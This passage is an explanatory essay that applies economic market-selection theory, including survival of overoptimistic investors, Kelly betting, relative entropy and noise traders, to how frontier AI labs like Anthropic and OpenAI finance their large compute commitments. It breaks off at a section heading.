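# Does capital favour overconfident AI developers? Market-selection theory and the funding of frontier AI labs

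## The question and the ideas it rests on

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets shift wealth towards traders with accurate beliefs until the others no longer influence the market. Economists have debated versions of it since the 1950s, first to explain which firms stay in business and later to explain which investors keep their money. If it holds, people who are too optimistic about an asset lose money to people who judge it correctly, and prices come to reflect the more accurate judgement. If it fails, optimists can keep their share of wealth permanently, and in some models they end up with all of it.

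The hypothesis matters in practice for frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These labs must raise or commit tens of billions of dollars before anyone knows what their next models can do or what customers will pay for them. Developers disagree about both, and so do investors. Whoever supplies the money therefore influences which developers can act on their beliefs.

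### Paying before the answer is in

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. The filing showed that it had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases, and that it must pay much of this even if its customers use little. Its customers have committed to far less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that about 80% of the company's $16.28 billion first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

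A compute commitment is a contract to pay for chips, data centres or cloud capacity in future years. Anthropic's commitments grew quickly, and in an amended filing of 10 November the company put its purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. As of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future services.

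OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faces the same problem. In February 2026 it told investors to expect a computing bill of around $600 billion, and by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). OpenAI also projected that it would burn $278 billion of cash, so it cannot fund itself from profits and depends on outside investors. In February these included Amazon and Nvidia, which also supply it with computing. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the deals together.

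### Where the idea of selection came from

The economist Armen Alchian argued that the textbook rule that firms "maximise profit" gives no guidance under uncertainty, because each course of action has a range of possible profits, only one of which will occur. For example, the rule can't tell a manager whether to choose a plan with a high average profit and a wide spread or one with a lower average and a narrow spread. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed looking at firms' results instead of their reasons. Firms that realise profits stay in business and firms that suffer losses disappear, whatever thinking led them there. The survivors only need to do better than their actual competitors, so they may not be good in any absolute sense.

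Alchian imagines travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. After a while only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might well call them foresighted. He borrows another example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and in each of them one player would have stayed ahead for a decade by luck alone. A long record of success therefore proves little until one knows how many people started. Alchian adds that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than the careful. His warning applies with some force to AI, where there are few firms, the record is short and the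 uncertainty is large.

Milton Friedman drew a bolder conclusion in 1953. He argued that because firms that fail to maximise their returns lose resources, economists may assume that the firms they observe behave as if they maximised. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that this differs from Alchian's claim, because selection can only work on behaviour that somebody tries. If no firm maximises profit, no profit-maximiser can win. Friedman also allowed that a firm that keeps losing money can carry on if someone outside keeps adding resources, and this exception covers a frontier lab that loses money.

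In the 1960s Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied the argument to investors. Cootner reasoned that traders who forecast prices better than average would grow richer, their forecasts would then carry more weight in the market, and prices would move closer to true values. People often credit this version to Friedman, but Blume and Easley (2006) consider this a mistake in *The Market Organism*. Friedman came close to it when discussing exchange rates. He argued that speculators who buy an overvalued currency and sell an undervalued one make no money in the long run and soon have to find other work, according to Market Monetarist's *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3*.

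In the modern theory of selection among investors, a trader "survives" if their share of total wealth does not shrink to zero in the long run, and "vanishes" if it does. A trader who ends up with all the wealth "dominates".

### Too optimistic, too sure, or neither

In everyday speech, "overconfidence" can mean either of two errors. Overoptimism means expecting a better outcome, on average, than the truth warrants. Overconfidence, strictly, means being surer of one's own estimate than the evidence warrants. Suppose that demand for a lab's models next year is equally likely to be worth $20 billion or $60 billion, which averages $40 billion. A chief executive who feels certain of $40 billion is overconfident but not overoptimistic, and needs protection against being wrong, such as a cancellation clause in the computing contract. A rival who thinks $30 billion and $90 billion equally likely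 expects $60 billion on average. The rival is overoptimistic and needs a lower forecast, but is if anything less sure than the facts justify.

Optimism about AI also has several objects, and a person can hold one kind without the others.

Optimism about progress is the belief that AI will advance fast. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent serving customers. Spending this way makes sense for a company that expects its future models to be much better than its present ones.

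Optimism about revenue is the belief that AI will earn a lot. One of OpenAI's revenue forecasts, for example, proved too high. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that the company's quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below its internal projections.

Optimism about safety is the belief that AI will not cause a catastrophe. A lab's leaders would be acting on this belief if they released a new model because they put its chance of causing a catastrophe at one in ten thousand. If the true chance were one in a hundred, they would be overoptimistic, even if they had accurately forecast the model's abilities and sales.

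These beliefs can conflict. Someone who expects very fast progress may fear catastrophe for that reason. Anthropic has signed contracts that pay off only if AI sells extremely well. But its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

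A bold forecast is an error only if the actual result falls short of it. Anthropic's first-half revenue rose by 1,300% in a year, to fourteen times its earlier level, so a mid-2025 forecast of a tenfold rise would have looked reckless but been too pessimistic. A forecast can also be too high for a business that is growing very fast. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. One missed quarter does not show that OpenAI is overoptimistic, because overoptimism means forecasting too high on average.

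Comparing a forecast with other people's forecasts can show that it is optimistic, but showing that it is wrong requires comparing it with the truth. That second comparison is easy in an economic model, because the modeller specifies the truth. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on one such model, sets the true average growth rate of the economy at μ and lets an investor believe it is μ + ωσ, where σ is the volatility of growth. The investor is an optimist if ω is above zero and a pessimist if it is below. Nobody can specify μ for AI, so observers tend to judge forecasters by the single history they see. Alchian noticed the same habit in how people judge those who depart from the rules, calling them innovators if they succeed and reckless if they fail.

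### Investors, developers and behaviour

Capital may select among investors, among developers or among ways of behaving, and much confusion comes from treating these as one process.

Investors who profit have more to invest next time, and those who lose money by paying too much for shares in AI companies have less. Market-selection theory describes this process formally.

Funding decisions affect which developers survive. Blume and Easley distinguish two ways losses can drive a firm out of the market. It can use up its retained earnings, or it can fail to raise new capital. Access to new capital matters far more for a lab that plans to spend more than it earns. As they note, the firm's fate then depends on that of its investors. An overoptimistic developer can last as long as equally overoptimistic investors have money left, and the market may take years to correct either of them.

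Behaviour here means how much risk a developer takes, whatever the reason. A lab may sign an enormous compute commitment because its leaders are optimistic, because they judge the odds correctly and do not mind risk, or because they are copying a rival whose large commitment paid off. Alchian expected much copying, since imitation is a natural response when nobody can work out what is best to do. Evidence that money flows to the biggest spenders therefore does not by itself show that it flows to people with inflated beliefs.

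A firm's survival is also a poor guide to whether it is well managed. Blume and Easley describe a result of Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that firms maximising the expected value of their dividends never let their reserves grow beyond a certain level, so a long enough run of losses bankrupts them. The policy that is best for the owners therefore differs from the one that keeps the firm alive longest.

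### Average wealth and typical wealth

Whether optimists survive depends on arithmetic that is easy to get wrong. For example, a person might start with $100 and stake everything, round after round, on a bet that is equally likely to multiply their wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss, in either order, leave the person with $90, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

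| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players are ahead. A few of them are so rich that they raise the average, while the typical player has lost nearly all of the original $100.

The log growth rate describes the typical player's experience. It is the average change in the logarithm of wealth per round, which for this bet is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, and over many independent rounds the average of the added terms settles at its expected value, so the player with the higher log growth rate ends up richer in the long run. The log growth rate is approximately the average return minus half the variance of returns, so higher volatility lowers growth when the average return is the same. For this bet, the approximation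 gives 0.05 − 0.101 = −0.051.

A player can do better by staking only a quarter of their wealth each round and keeping the rest in cash. Their wealth then grows at about 0.62% a round, the highest rate this bet allows. The Kelly rule is to choose the stake with the highest growth rate. Staking half reduces the log growth rate to zero, and staking more than half makes it negative.

A player's beliefs affect growth through the size of the stake. A player who follows the Kelly rule but puts the chance of winning at 55% will stake 47.5% of their wealth and grow at only 0.12% a round. At a believed chance of 60%, the stake rises to 70% and wealth typically shrinks by 1.4% a round. The growth that each player gives up, compared with someone who knows the chance is 50%, equals the relative entropy of their belief. Relative entropy measures how far a belief lies from the true probabilities, and it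 is zero when the belief is right. If p is the true probability of each outcome and q the believed one, it is the sum over all outcomes of p × ln(p/q). Pessimism also reduces growth, and a player who puts the chance of winning at 45% gives up exactly as much as one who puts it at 55%.

Few people choose their stakes by the Kelly rule, though, and attitudes to risk differ. Risk aversion, written γ, describes how much expected gain a person gives up to avoid uncertainty. A person with γ = 0 cares only about the average and values one round of the all-or-nothing bet with $100 at $105. A person with γ = 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, ranks gambles by their log growth rate and values the same round at $94.87. With γ = 2, the value falls to $85.71.

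Most investors dislike risk, so they will hold a risky asset only if it returns more on average than a safe one. The extra return is the risk premium. In the model QuantEcon presents, the premium equals γσ² when the investors who set the price have accurate beliefs. With γ = 3 and a volatility of 20%, that is 12% a year. If those investors are optimistic, they push up the price and shrink the premium. But a lone optimist among accurate investors buys more of the risky asset than the others do and so earns more of the premium, despite having mistaken beliefs.

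Whether markets select for accurate beliefs also depends on which bets people can make. A market is complete if people can bet on or insure against every possible outcome, and incomplete otherwise. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that selection for accurate beliefs can fail when markets are incomplete. The market for shares in AI labs has had large gaps of this kind. Until Anthropic listed, its shares had no public market, so sceptics who thought the company overvalued could not sell them short on an exchange. They could decline to invest, but that would not move any of the optimists' money to them.

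## When accurate beliefs win

The market selection hypothesis would hold under fairly general conditions if investors could bet on every possible outcome, which they cannot do with AI labs. Economists proved this in stages. In 1992 Blume and Easley studied traders who follow set rules for saving and investing. If all traders save the same share of their wealth, one who maximises the log growth rate ends up with all the wealth. When no trader maximises that rate, the winner need not be the one with the best forecasts.

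Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, removed this exception by letting traders choose how much to save. Among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately become the richest, and the others are driven out of the market. Blume and Easley (2006) generalised the result, showing that in complete markets only patience and beliefs determine who survives, so a trader's attitude to risk makes no difference.

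Besides complete markets, the result needs two main assumptions. First, total wealth must stay between fixed upper and lower limits, so the economy can fluctuate but cannot grow for ever. Second, traders must value a plan by adding up the utility of consumption at each date, with less weight on later dates. The result can fail if any of these three assumptions does not hold.

### Two investors and one product

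Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, work through a simple case with two possible outcomes. Suppose an AI product has a true 0.6 chance of succeeding in each round. One investor believes the chance is 0.6 and the other believes it is 0.8. They can buy claims that pay $1 if the product succeeds and claims that pay $1 if it fails. Both have logarithmic utility and save the same share of their wealth. Investors with logarithmic utility divide their savings between the two claims in proportion to the probabilities they believe, so the overoptimist puts 80 cents of every dollar saved on success and the accurate investor puts 60 cents.

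If each invests $100, they bet a total of $140 on success and $60 on failure, and the holders of the winning claims share the $200 in proportion to their bets. After a success, the overoptimist has $114.29 and the accurate investor has $85.71. After a failure, they have $66.67 and $133.33. The ratio of the overoptimist's wealth to the accurate investor's is therefore multiplied by 4/3 after a success and by 1/2 after a failure. These multipliers are the ratios of the probabilities the two investors gave to the outcome, 0.8/0.6 and 0.2/0.4. Both investors pay the same prices, so prices cancel out and the same two multipliers apply in every round.

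The average change in the logarithm of this ratio is

0.6 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ −0.105.

That is minus the relative entropy of the overoptimist's belief. The accurate investor's relative entropy is zero. The logarithm of the wealth ratio between any two such investors changes each round, on average, by the difference between their relative entropies, so the wealth of the one with the larger relative entropy shrinks toward zero relative to the other's. Here the overoptimist's relative wealth typically halves every 6.6 rounds (ln 2 / 0.105 ≈ 6.6).

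The process is much less predictable over a few rounds. The product succeeds 60% of the time, and the overoptimist gains ground whenever it does, but stays ahead only if it succeeds in more than about 71% of rounds.

| Rounds | Chance that the overoptimist is ahead | Overoptimist's wealth per $100 of the accurate investor's, if exactly 60% of rounds succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | $59 |
| 10 | 17% | $35 |
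| 20 | 13% | $12 |
| 100 | 1.5% | less than 1 cent |

As in the repeated bet described earlier, a few very lucky sequences of outcomes keep the average wealth ratio from falling. If the product succeeded 20 times in a row, the overoptimist would be 315 times as rich as the accurate investor.

Being certain of success is far more dangerous for an investor than being optimistic about it. An investor who is certain bets nothing on failure, and so loses everything the first time the product fails. Such a belief has infinite relative entropy.

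Blume and Easley also explain the result intuitively. Over a very long run the product will succeed in about 60% of rounds, but the overoptimist expects about 80% and considers 60% practically impossible. The overoptimist therefore sells all claims to wealth in the histories with 60% success in exchange for more wealth in the histories with 80%. The accurate investor makes the opposite trade and ends up owning everything in the histories that actually occur.

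### What happens to prices

In this example the price of a claim on success is the average of the investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. It starts at 0.70, rises to 0.71 after one success or falls to 0.67 after one failure, and eventually settles at 0.60. Blume and Easley point out that wealth shares change by the same formula as the probabilities of rival hypotheses under Bayes' rule. Each investor's share corresponds to the probability that the investor's belief is correct.

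Long-run prices are therefore only as accurate as the most accurate investor's beliefs. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, and one investor believes it is 0.4 while the other believes it is 0.8. Both are wrong by 0.2, but the first investor's belief has the lower relative entropy (0.081 against 0.105), so that investor ends up with almost all the wealth. The price then settles at 0.4, which is too pessimistic.

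Selection can even make prices less accurate. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes how a market that selects the single most accurate trader loses the benefit of opposite errors cancelling out. For example, suppose the true probability of an event is 0.6, and two equally rich investors believe it is 0.5 and 0.7. Together they set a price of 0.6. The investor who believes 0.5 has a slightly lower relative entropy, at 0.020 against 0.023, and will very slowly drive out the other, moving the price from 0.6 to 0.5.

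### Patience can make up for error

The result does not depend on logarithmic utility. In a complete market, traders keep exchanging claims until no further exchange would benefit both sides. At that point the following product is the same for every trader, after every possible history of outcomes up to date t:

λ × βᵗ × u′(c) × p(history)

Here p(history) is the probability the trader assigned in advance to that history, and u′(c) is marginal utility, the value to the trader of a little more consumption. The discount factor β, which measures patience, is the weight the trader puts on the next period relative to this one. The constant λ reflects how rich the trader was at the start.

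Suppose two traders are equally patient and one is more accurate. Over time, the accurate trader's p(history) becomes enormous relative to the other's, so the other's marginal utility must become enormous relative to the accurate trader's. The accurate trader's marginal utility cannot fall towards zero, because total consumption has an upper limit. The inaccurate trader's must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if that trader's consumption shrinks to nothing. Risk aversion affects how fast this happens but not which trader wins. Less risk-averse traders bet more aggressively, so their wealth shares move faster.

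Blume and Easley compare traders who differ in both patience and accuracy using a survival index, ln β minus relative entropy, where β is the trader's discount factor. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. Greater patience can therefore offset an error in beliefs. For the overoptimist, who believes 0.8, this takes a discount factor about 11% higher than the accurate investor's. If the overoptimist's β is 0.96 and the accurate investor's is 0.86, their indices are −0.145 and −0.151, and the accurate investor vanishes. If the accurate investor's β is 0.90 instead, the overoptimist vanishes.

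A difference of 11% in each round is very large, but a much smaller one can offset a small error. An investor who puts the probability at 0.65 has a relative entropy of 0.0054, which a discount factor about half a per cent higher offsets. Mildly overoptimistic investors who save a little more than others can therefore win even in a market that meets all the assumptions. Prices will then stay wrong permanently, even though at least one investor had accurate beliefs.

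### How long selection takes

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied investors who misjudge the economy's average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, those with incorrect beliefs cannot survive. But when Yan gave the model realistic values, the process of eliminating them was "excessively slow".

If returns follow a bell curve, the relative entropy per year is half the square of the ratio of the investor's error to the market's volatility. An investor who expects an annual return two percentage points too high, in a market with 20% volatility, has a relative entropy of ½ × (0.02/0.20)² = 0.005. With logarithmic utility, an investor with this error would take about 140 years to lose half their relative wealth and 600 years to lose 95% of it. The error is small compared with the market's ordinary fluctuations, so chance gains and losses obscure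 its effect for generations.

Markets can eliminate irrational investors much faster when those investors make many separate bets. Fedyk and Walden (2007) found in *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces* that the time needed is often inversely proportional to the number of stocks. A market with 500 stocks could therefore do in roughly a year what would take five centuries in a market with only one. An investor who misjudges 500 stocks makes 500 errors a year, and their good and bad luck largely cancels out. When Fedyk and Walden fitted their model to US stock data, an irrational investor lasted about fifty years, probably because share prices tend to rise and fall together, which leaves fewer separate bets.

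A later calibration found faster losses. *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) estimated that an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years. Estimates for the stock market therefore range from decades to centuries, depending mainly on how many independent bets a mistaken investor makes.

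### Investors who learn

The investors in these examples never change their minds. A Bayesian investor starts with several hypotheses about the odds, gives each a weight, and moves weight towards those that predicted the outcomes best. Starting with equal weight on 0.6 and 0.8 is the same as giving half the money to someone who always believes 0.6 and half to someone who always believes 0.8. If either belief is correct, the Bayesian investor survives, because they always have at least half as much as an investor who started with the same sum and knew the truth all along.

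The same reasoning covers any finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. A longer list lowers the guaranteed share, but never to zero. A learner who considers every probability from 0 to 1 does worse. An investor who knew the odds from the start is about 8 times as rich as this learner after 100 rounds with 60 successes, and about 81 times as rich after 10,000 rounds with 6,000 successes. The learner's beliefs approach the truth, but too slowly to keep the learner's share of wealth from shrinking toward zero.

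*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesians with no-regret learners, which are algorithms from computer science that need no list of hypotheses. An investor's regret is the gap between the logarithm of their wealth and the logarithm of what they would have had under the best fixed division of their money, chosen in hindsight. A no-regret learner adjusts its investments so that its average regret per round goes to zero. The difference between two investors' regrets equals the change in the logarithm of their wealth ratio, so an investor survives only if their regret stays within a fixed distance of every competitor's.

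Good no-regret algorithms keep total regret roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Computer scientists usually count this as success, but it isn't enough to survive against a Bayesian whose finite list of possible models includes the true one. The Bayesian's expected regret never exceeds a constant, so the gap between them keeps widening and the Bayesian drives the no-regret learner out of the market.

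The ranking reverses if all the Bayesian's hypotheses are wrong, even slightly. The Bayesian then settles on the hypothesis nearest the truth and loses a fixed amount per round on average, like the investor who always believes 0.8. Easley and colleagues simulated this with a true probability of 0.7. The Bayesian considered 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, while the no-regret learner chose among 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. In the second half of the million-round simulation, the no-regret learner almost always held nearly all the wealth.

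In the first 10,000 rounds, however, the mistaken Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half of the time. Against an investor who knew the odds, the Bayesian's relative wealth would have halved roughly every 25 rounds. How long a mistaken investor survives therefore depends on both the size of the mistake and how quickly competitors learn the true odds. Against an accurate Bayesian, survival time is at most proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error in the believed probabilities, so halving the error can quadruple survival time. The limit is longer against slower learners, up to a time proportional to 1/ε⁴ against a learner whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

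Errors in learning can be as damaging as errors in the list of hypotheses. Easley and colleagues considered a Bayesian investor whose list includes the right hypothesis, but who randomly gives each new result slightly too much or too little weight, though the weight is correct on average. This investor's beliefs never settle, and the investor will lose to any competitor whose beliefs converge on the truth.

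Changing odds cause trouble for a different reason: an investor who was justifiably confident under the old odds is slow to notice the new ones. Suppose a Bayesian considers only two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, and the true probability is 0.6 for the first 100 rounds. The Bayesian will typically end up giving odds of about 3,300 to 1 in favour of 0.6. If the true probability then switches to 0.4, it takes roughly another 100 rounds of losses before the Bayesian considers the two equally likely.

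Easley and colleagues propose two remedies. One adds a small amount of weight to every hypothesis after each round, so that none is effectively ruled out. This keeps regret below a constant with high probability if the odds never change, and makes it grow only logarithmically if they change a few times. The other starts with the Bayesian method and switches permanently to a no-regret algorithm if it falls too far behind.

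### Lucky winners and followers

The argument that markets select for accurate beliefs also depends on a limited number of different opinions. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, describes a market with infinitely many. Traders bet on the colour of the next ball from an urn that starts with one red ball and one white. After each draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. Skilled traders can see the contents of the urn, so they always know the odds. Each unskilled trader assumes a fixed probability of red, and together their probabilities cover every value between 0 and 1.

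If all traders have a risk aversion γ below 1, the skilled group's share of wealth falls to zero. The proportion of red balls settles at a value nobody could have known in advance, but one of the unskilled traders will have guessed it. Each unskilled trader expects to profit greatly from their own forecast, and people with low risk aversion save more when they expect higher returns. The unskilled group therefore saves more than the skilled one and ends up with all the wealth, which goes to the members who happened to guess right. Prices still become accurate, because the unskilled traders' beliefs taken together match the true odds. Accurate prices therefore don't prove that the traders who became rich were skilled.

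A trader might instead copy whoever has done best so far. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, shows that this can lead to ruin even when trading costs nothing. Suppose a coin is fair, but one trader believes the probability of heads is 0.6 and another believes it is 0.4. They are equally wrong, so the lead passes back and forth between them forever. A follower who switches only after a new leader has emerged bets on the wrong side during each change. In this example, the follower's wealth relative to the leader's falls by a third with each change, and after ten changes it is less than 2% of what it was at the start.

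Comparing traders two at a time would miss this. Under one criterion Blume and Easley published in 2006, the follower would even take over the market. When traders are equally patient, Massari's test compares each trader's beliefs with those of a Bayesian who gives some weight to every belief in the market. Traders whose beliefs are less accurate than the Bayesian's vanish, and the rest survive.

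### Few bets and changing odds in AI

As in these models, investors in frontier AI who profit have more to invest next time. Easley and colleagues consider this feedback essential and regard the exact form of the securities as a modelling convenience. Most of the models' other conditions don't hold for frontier AI, and the most serious problem is probably that there are too few rounds of investment.

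Luck averages out over hundreds of bets, but a lab cannot sign hundreds of compute commitments worth tens of billions of dollars each. If investors faced one bet of this size each year, with the odds in the example, the overoptimist would still have a one in three chance of being ahead after five years. That chance would fall to 13% after twenty bets, but these would take until 2046, a year after Anthropic's present computing obligations end.

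Spreading money across several labs adds fewer rounds than it seems to. All the labs depend on demand for AI and on continued technical progress, so their fortunes tend to rise and fall together. AI investors are therefore closer to the one-stock case than to the 500-stock case.

A run of good results also favours the most extreme optimists, whether or not they are right. If the product, whose true probability of success is 0.6, succeeds five times running, the investor who puts that probability at 0.8 becomes about four times as rich as the accurate one, and an investor who puts it at 0.95 becomes ten times as rich. Two failures would then leave the 0.95 investor with less than a sixth of the accurate investor's wealth. Bold AI investors' profits during the industry's rapid growth are therefore weak evidence that they judged the odds well.

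The odds of success also change over time. Each generation of models has different costs, competitors and customers, so success with one is only weak evidence about the next. An investor who became very confident during earlier rounds may be like the Bayesian whose odds have just switched, and may keep funding labs on the old assumptions for years.

One of the theory's predictions about developers applies immediately. Blume and Easley note that if markets were complete and all investors had correct beliefs, firms that fail to maximise profits would never receive any capital. An overoptimistic lab whose plans are bad investments can therefore raise money only if some investors share its mistake or markets are incomplete. The arithmetic above suggests that investors who share the mistake could take decades to run out of money, so they are likely to change their minds first.

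## When optimists survive or take over

An overoptimistic investor can end up richer than an accurate one by earning more of the risk premium. Whether the extra premium outweighs the cost of the mistake depends on how big the mistake is, how much investors dislike risk and how much they save.

### Profiting from a risk of one's own making

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) describes a market with two assets that pay the same fixed dividend, r. The safe asset always costs 1, because anyone can exchange a unit of it for a unit of goods. The risky asset is in fixed supply, so its price depends on what the next buyers will pay. Some buyers are noise traders, who act on signals that carry no information. They overestimate next period's price by a random amount with mean m and standard deviation s. The other investors know the true odds. Everybody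 buys when young and must sell when old, so an accurate investor who finds the risky asset cheap may have to sell it when noise traders are gloomy. The noise traders' changing moods are the only source of risk in the model.

On average, noise traders earn more than accurate investors by

m − (1 + r)²(m² + s²) / (2ans²)

where n is the noise traders' share of all investors and a measures how much investors dislike a gamble of a fixed size in dollars.

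The first m is the gain from holding more of the risky asset. The m² is a loss noise traders cause themselves, because their buying raises the price and so reduces the premium. The s² beside it reflects bad timing, since noise traders buy most when other noise traders are buying too. De Long and colleagues call this the Friedman effect, because Friedman expected it to ruin them. The s² in the denominator reflects the danger of betting against noise traders when their moods are unpredictable, which makes accurate investors hold back. In the algebra, this exactly offsets the bad timing and also shrinks the m² term, so more erratic moods raise the noise traders' relative return.

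Noise traders earn more than accurate investors only if they are moderately bullish. Those who are pessimistic on average always earn less, and so do those who are wildly optimistic. If (1 + r)²/(2an) equals a quarter of s, for example, noise traders earn more when m is between about 0.27 and 3.7 times s.

A higher average return does not guarantee survival, as the earlier example of a repeated bet with a rising average and a falling median showed. De Long and colleagues warn that their noise traders might have a small chance of great wealth and be poor "virtually for certain". They could not find a tractable way to follow wealth over many periods, so they studied imitation instead. In one version, a few members of each generation switch to whichever strategy has recently earned more, much as a pension fund might choose a new manager. Noise traders then tend to take over if they start above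 a certain share of the population, and to disappear if they start below it. When dividends are also risky, noise traders keep a positive average share in the long run. But if newcomers copy the strategy that left its followers better off after allowing for risk, noise traders lose their influence.

### Excessive caution

In a 1991 paper, the same economists studied whether noise traders survive. They considered noise traders with a negligible share of wealth and assumed that such traders do not affect prices. The noise traders' wealth could still grow faster than that of accurate investors, which would let them recover from their losses.

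The Kelly rule explains how. Suppose a risky asset has a premium P and volatility σ, and an investor keeps a fraction h of their wealth in it. Their log growth rate exceeds the safe interest rate by

hP − ½h²σ²

Wealth grows fastest in the long run when h = P/σ², the Kelly stake. An accurate investor with risk aversion γ chooses P/(γσ²) instead. With γ = 3, they hold a third of the Kelly stake, accepting slower growth in return for less volatile wealth. A mild optimist holds somewhat more, so their wealth grows faster.

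Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, tested the argument in a model that works out prices as well. Two traders start with half a share each in a stock that pays one dividend, at a distant final date. They care only about their wealth on that date and have the same constant γ, which is at least 1. The expected dividend grows at an average rate that one trader knows and the other overstates by δ a year. The logarithm of the mistaken trader's final wealth relative to the accurate trader's is, on average, the length of the horizon multiplied by

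(δ/2γ) × [2(γ − 1) − δ/σ²]

This is positive if δ is above zero and below 2(γ − 1)σ². An optimist in that range ends up with all the wealth in the long run. Against a more extreme optimist or any pessimist, the accurate trader ends up with all of it instead. With γ = 3 and a volatility of 3%, the range covers optimists who overstate annual growth by up to 0.36 percentage points.

At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), the upper limit is zero, so no degree of optimism helps. An accurate trader with this utility already holds the Kelly portfolio, and any mistaken belief moves a trader away from it.

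Kogan and colleagues also found that the 1991 shortcut can give the wrong answer. Applied to this example, it predicts that both traders survive if δ is between 0.22 and 1.08 points, but in the full solution the optimist vanishes if δ is above 0.36 points. A nearly ruined optimist considers a boom quite likely, expects it to change the returns on offer, and borrows in anticipation. The shortcut leaves this out because it assumes that the optimist invests as if conditions will never change. An optimist who overstates growth by 0.5 points keeps about 6.6 times their wealth in the stock for roughly the first half of the horizon, whereas the shortcut assumes 2.9 times.

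A trader whose share of total wealth falls towards zero in this model may still be getting richer. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003) therefore distinguish relative from absolute extinction in an earlier draft. With logarithmic utility, a mistaken trader's wealth grows at the economy's log growth rate minus the relative entropy of their belief. If those are 2% and 0.5% a year, the trader's wealth grows by 1.5% a year even as their share shrinks, so they would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

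### Influence without wealth

Friedman's argument assumes that traders who lose their money also lose their influence on prices. Kogan and colleagues show that traders with almost no money can still affect prices, starting with a one-period example. A stock will pay a dividend between 0 and 1, with higher dividends more likely. If everyone has logarithmic utility and accurate beliefs, the stock's price relative to a safe bond is 0.50. If a trader with almost no money then enters and buys claims that pay mainly when the dividend is close to zero, that price falls to about 0.25.

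Such a small trader can halve the stock's price because goods are very scarce when the dividend is near zero. The trader takes most of the goods in those outcomes, which makes claims that pay off in them far more expensive. A bond pays in full in those outcomes while the stock pays almost nothing, so the stock loses value relative to the bond.

The same thing can happen slowly. In a simulation with a horizon of 400 years, logarithmic utility and a volatility of 15%, one trader is a pessimist who understates annual growth by 4.5 percentage points. By year 150 the accurate trader almost certainly owns nearly everything, yet the stock's expected return per unit of risk is still about 0.45, three times what it would be without the pessimist.

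When γ is above 1, an optimist too extreme to survive has no such lasting effect on the price, which in the long run is the one accurate traders would set alone. An optimist who wins shares influence over the price with the accurate trader for a long time. With γ = 3, a volatility of 3% and an overstatement of 0.18 points, the price reflects both traders' beliefs for half the horizon. If AI investors behaved like this, a few pessimists with almost no money left could keep AI share prices down by buying insurance against a crash, but optimists who had lost their money could not keep prices up.

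These results come from a model in which traders consume nothing until the end. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) let traders consume along the way and allowed a much wider range of preferences. Assuming that traders' beliefs never converge, they proved that the trader with accurate beliefs wins if either total consumption stays between fixed positive limits, as in the complete-market theorem, or relative risk aversion has an upper limit. In both cases the losing trader also stops affecting the prices of claims on particular outcomes, which is a stricter test of influence than the 2004 draft used.

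A constant γ satisfies the second condition. So, at least with standard preferences, the optimist who wins in the earlier model loses when people can spend along the way.

If neither condition holds, mistaken traders may survive. Kogan and colleagues give an example in which the economy grows and people become more risk-averse as they get richer. The accurate trader pulls ahead but then becomes more cautious, which allows the mistaken trader to catch up. Here, even a slow rise in risk aversion is enough for the mistaken trader to survive. In another example, the mistaken trader's share of consumption falls towards zero but fluctuates enough to keep affecting prices indefinitely.

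### Three channels

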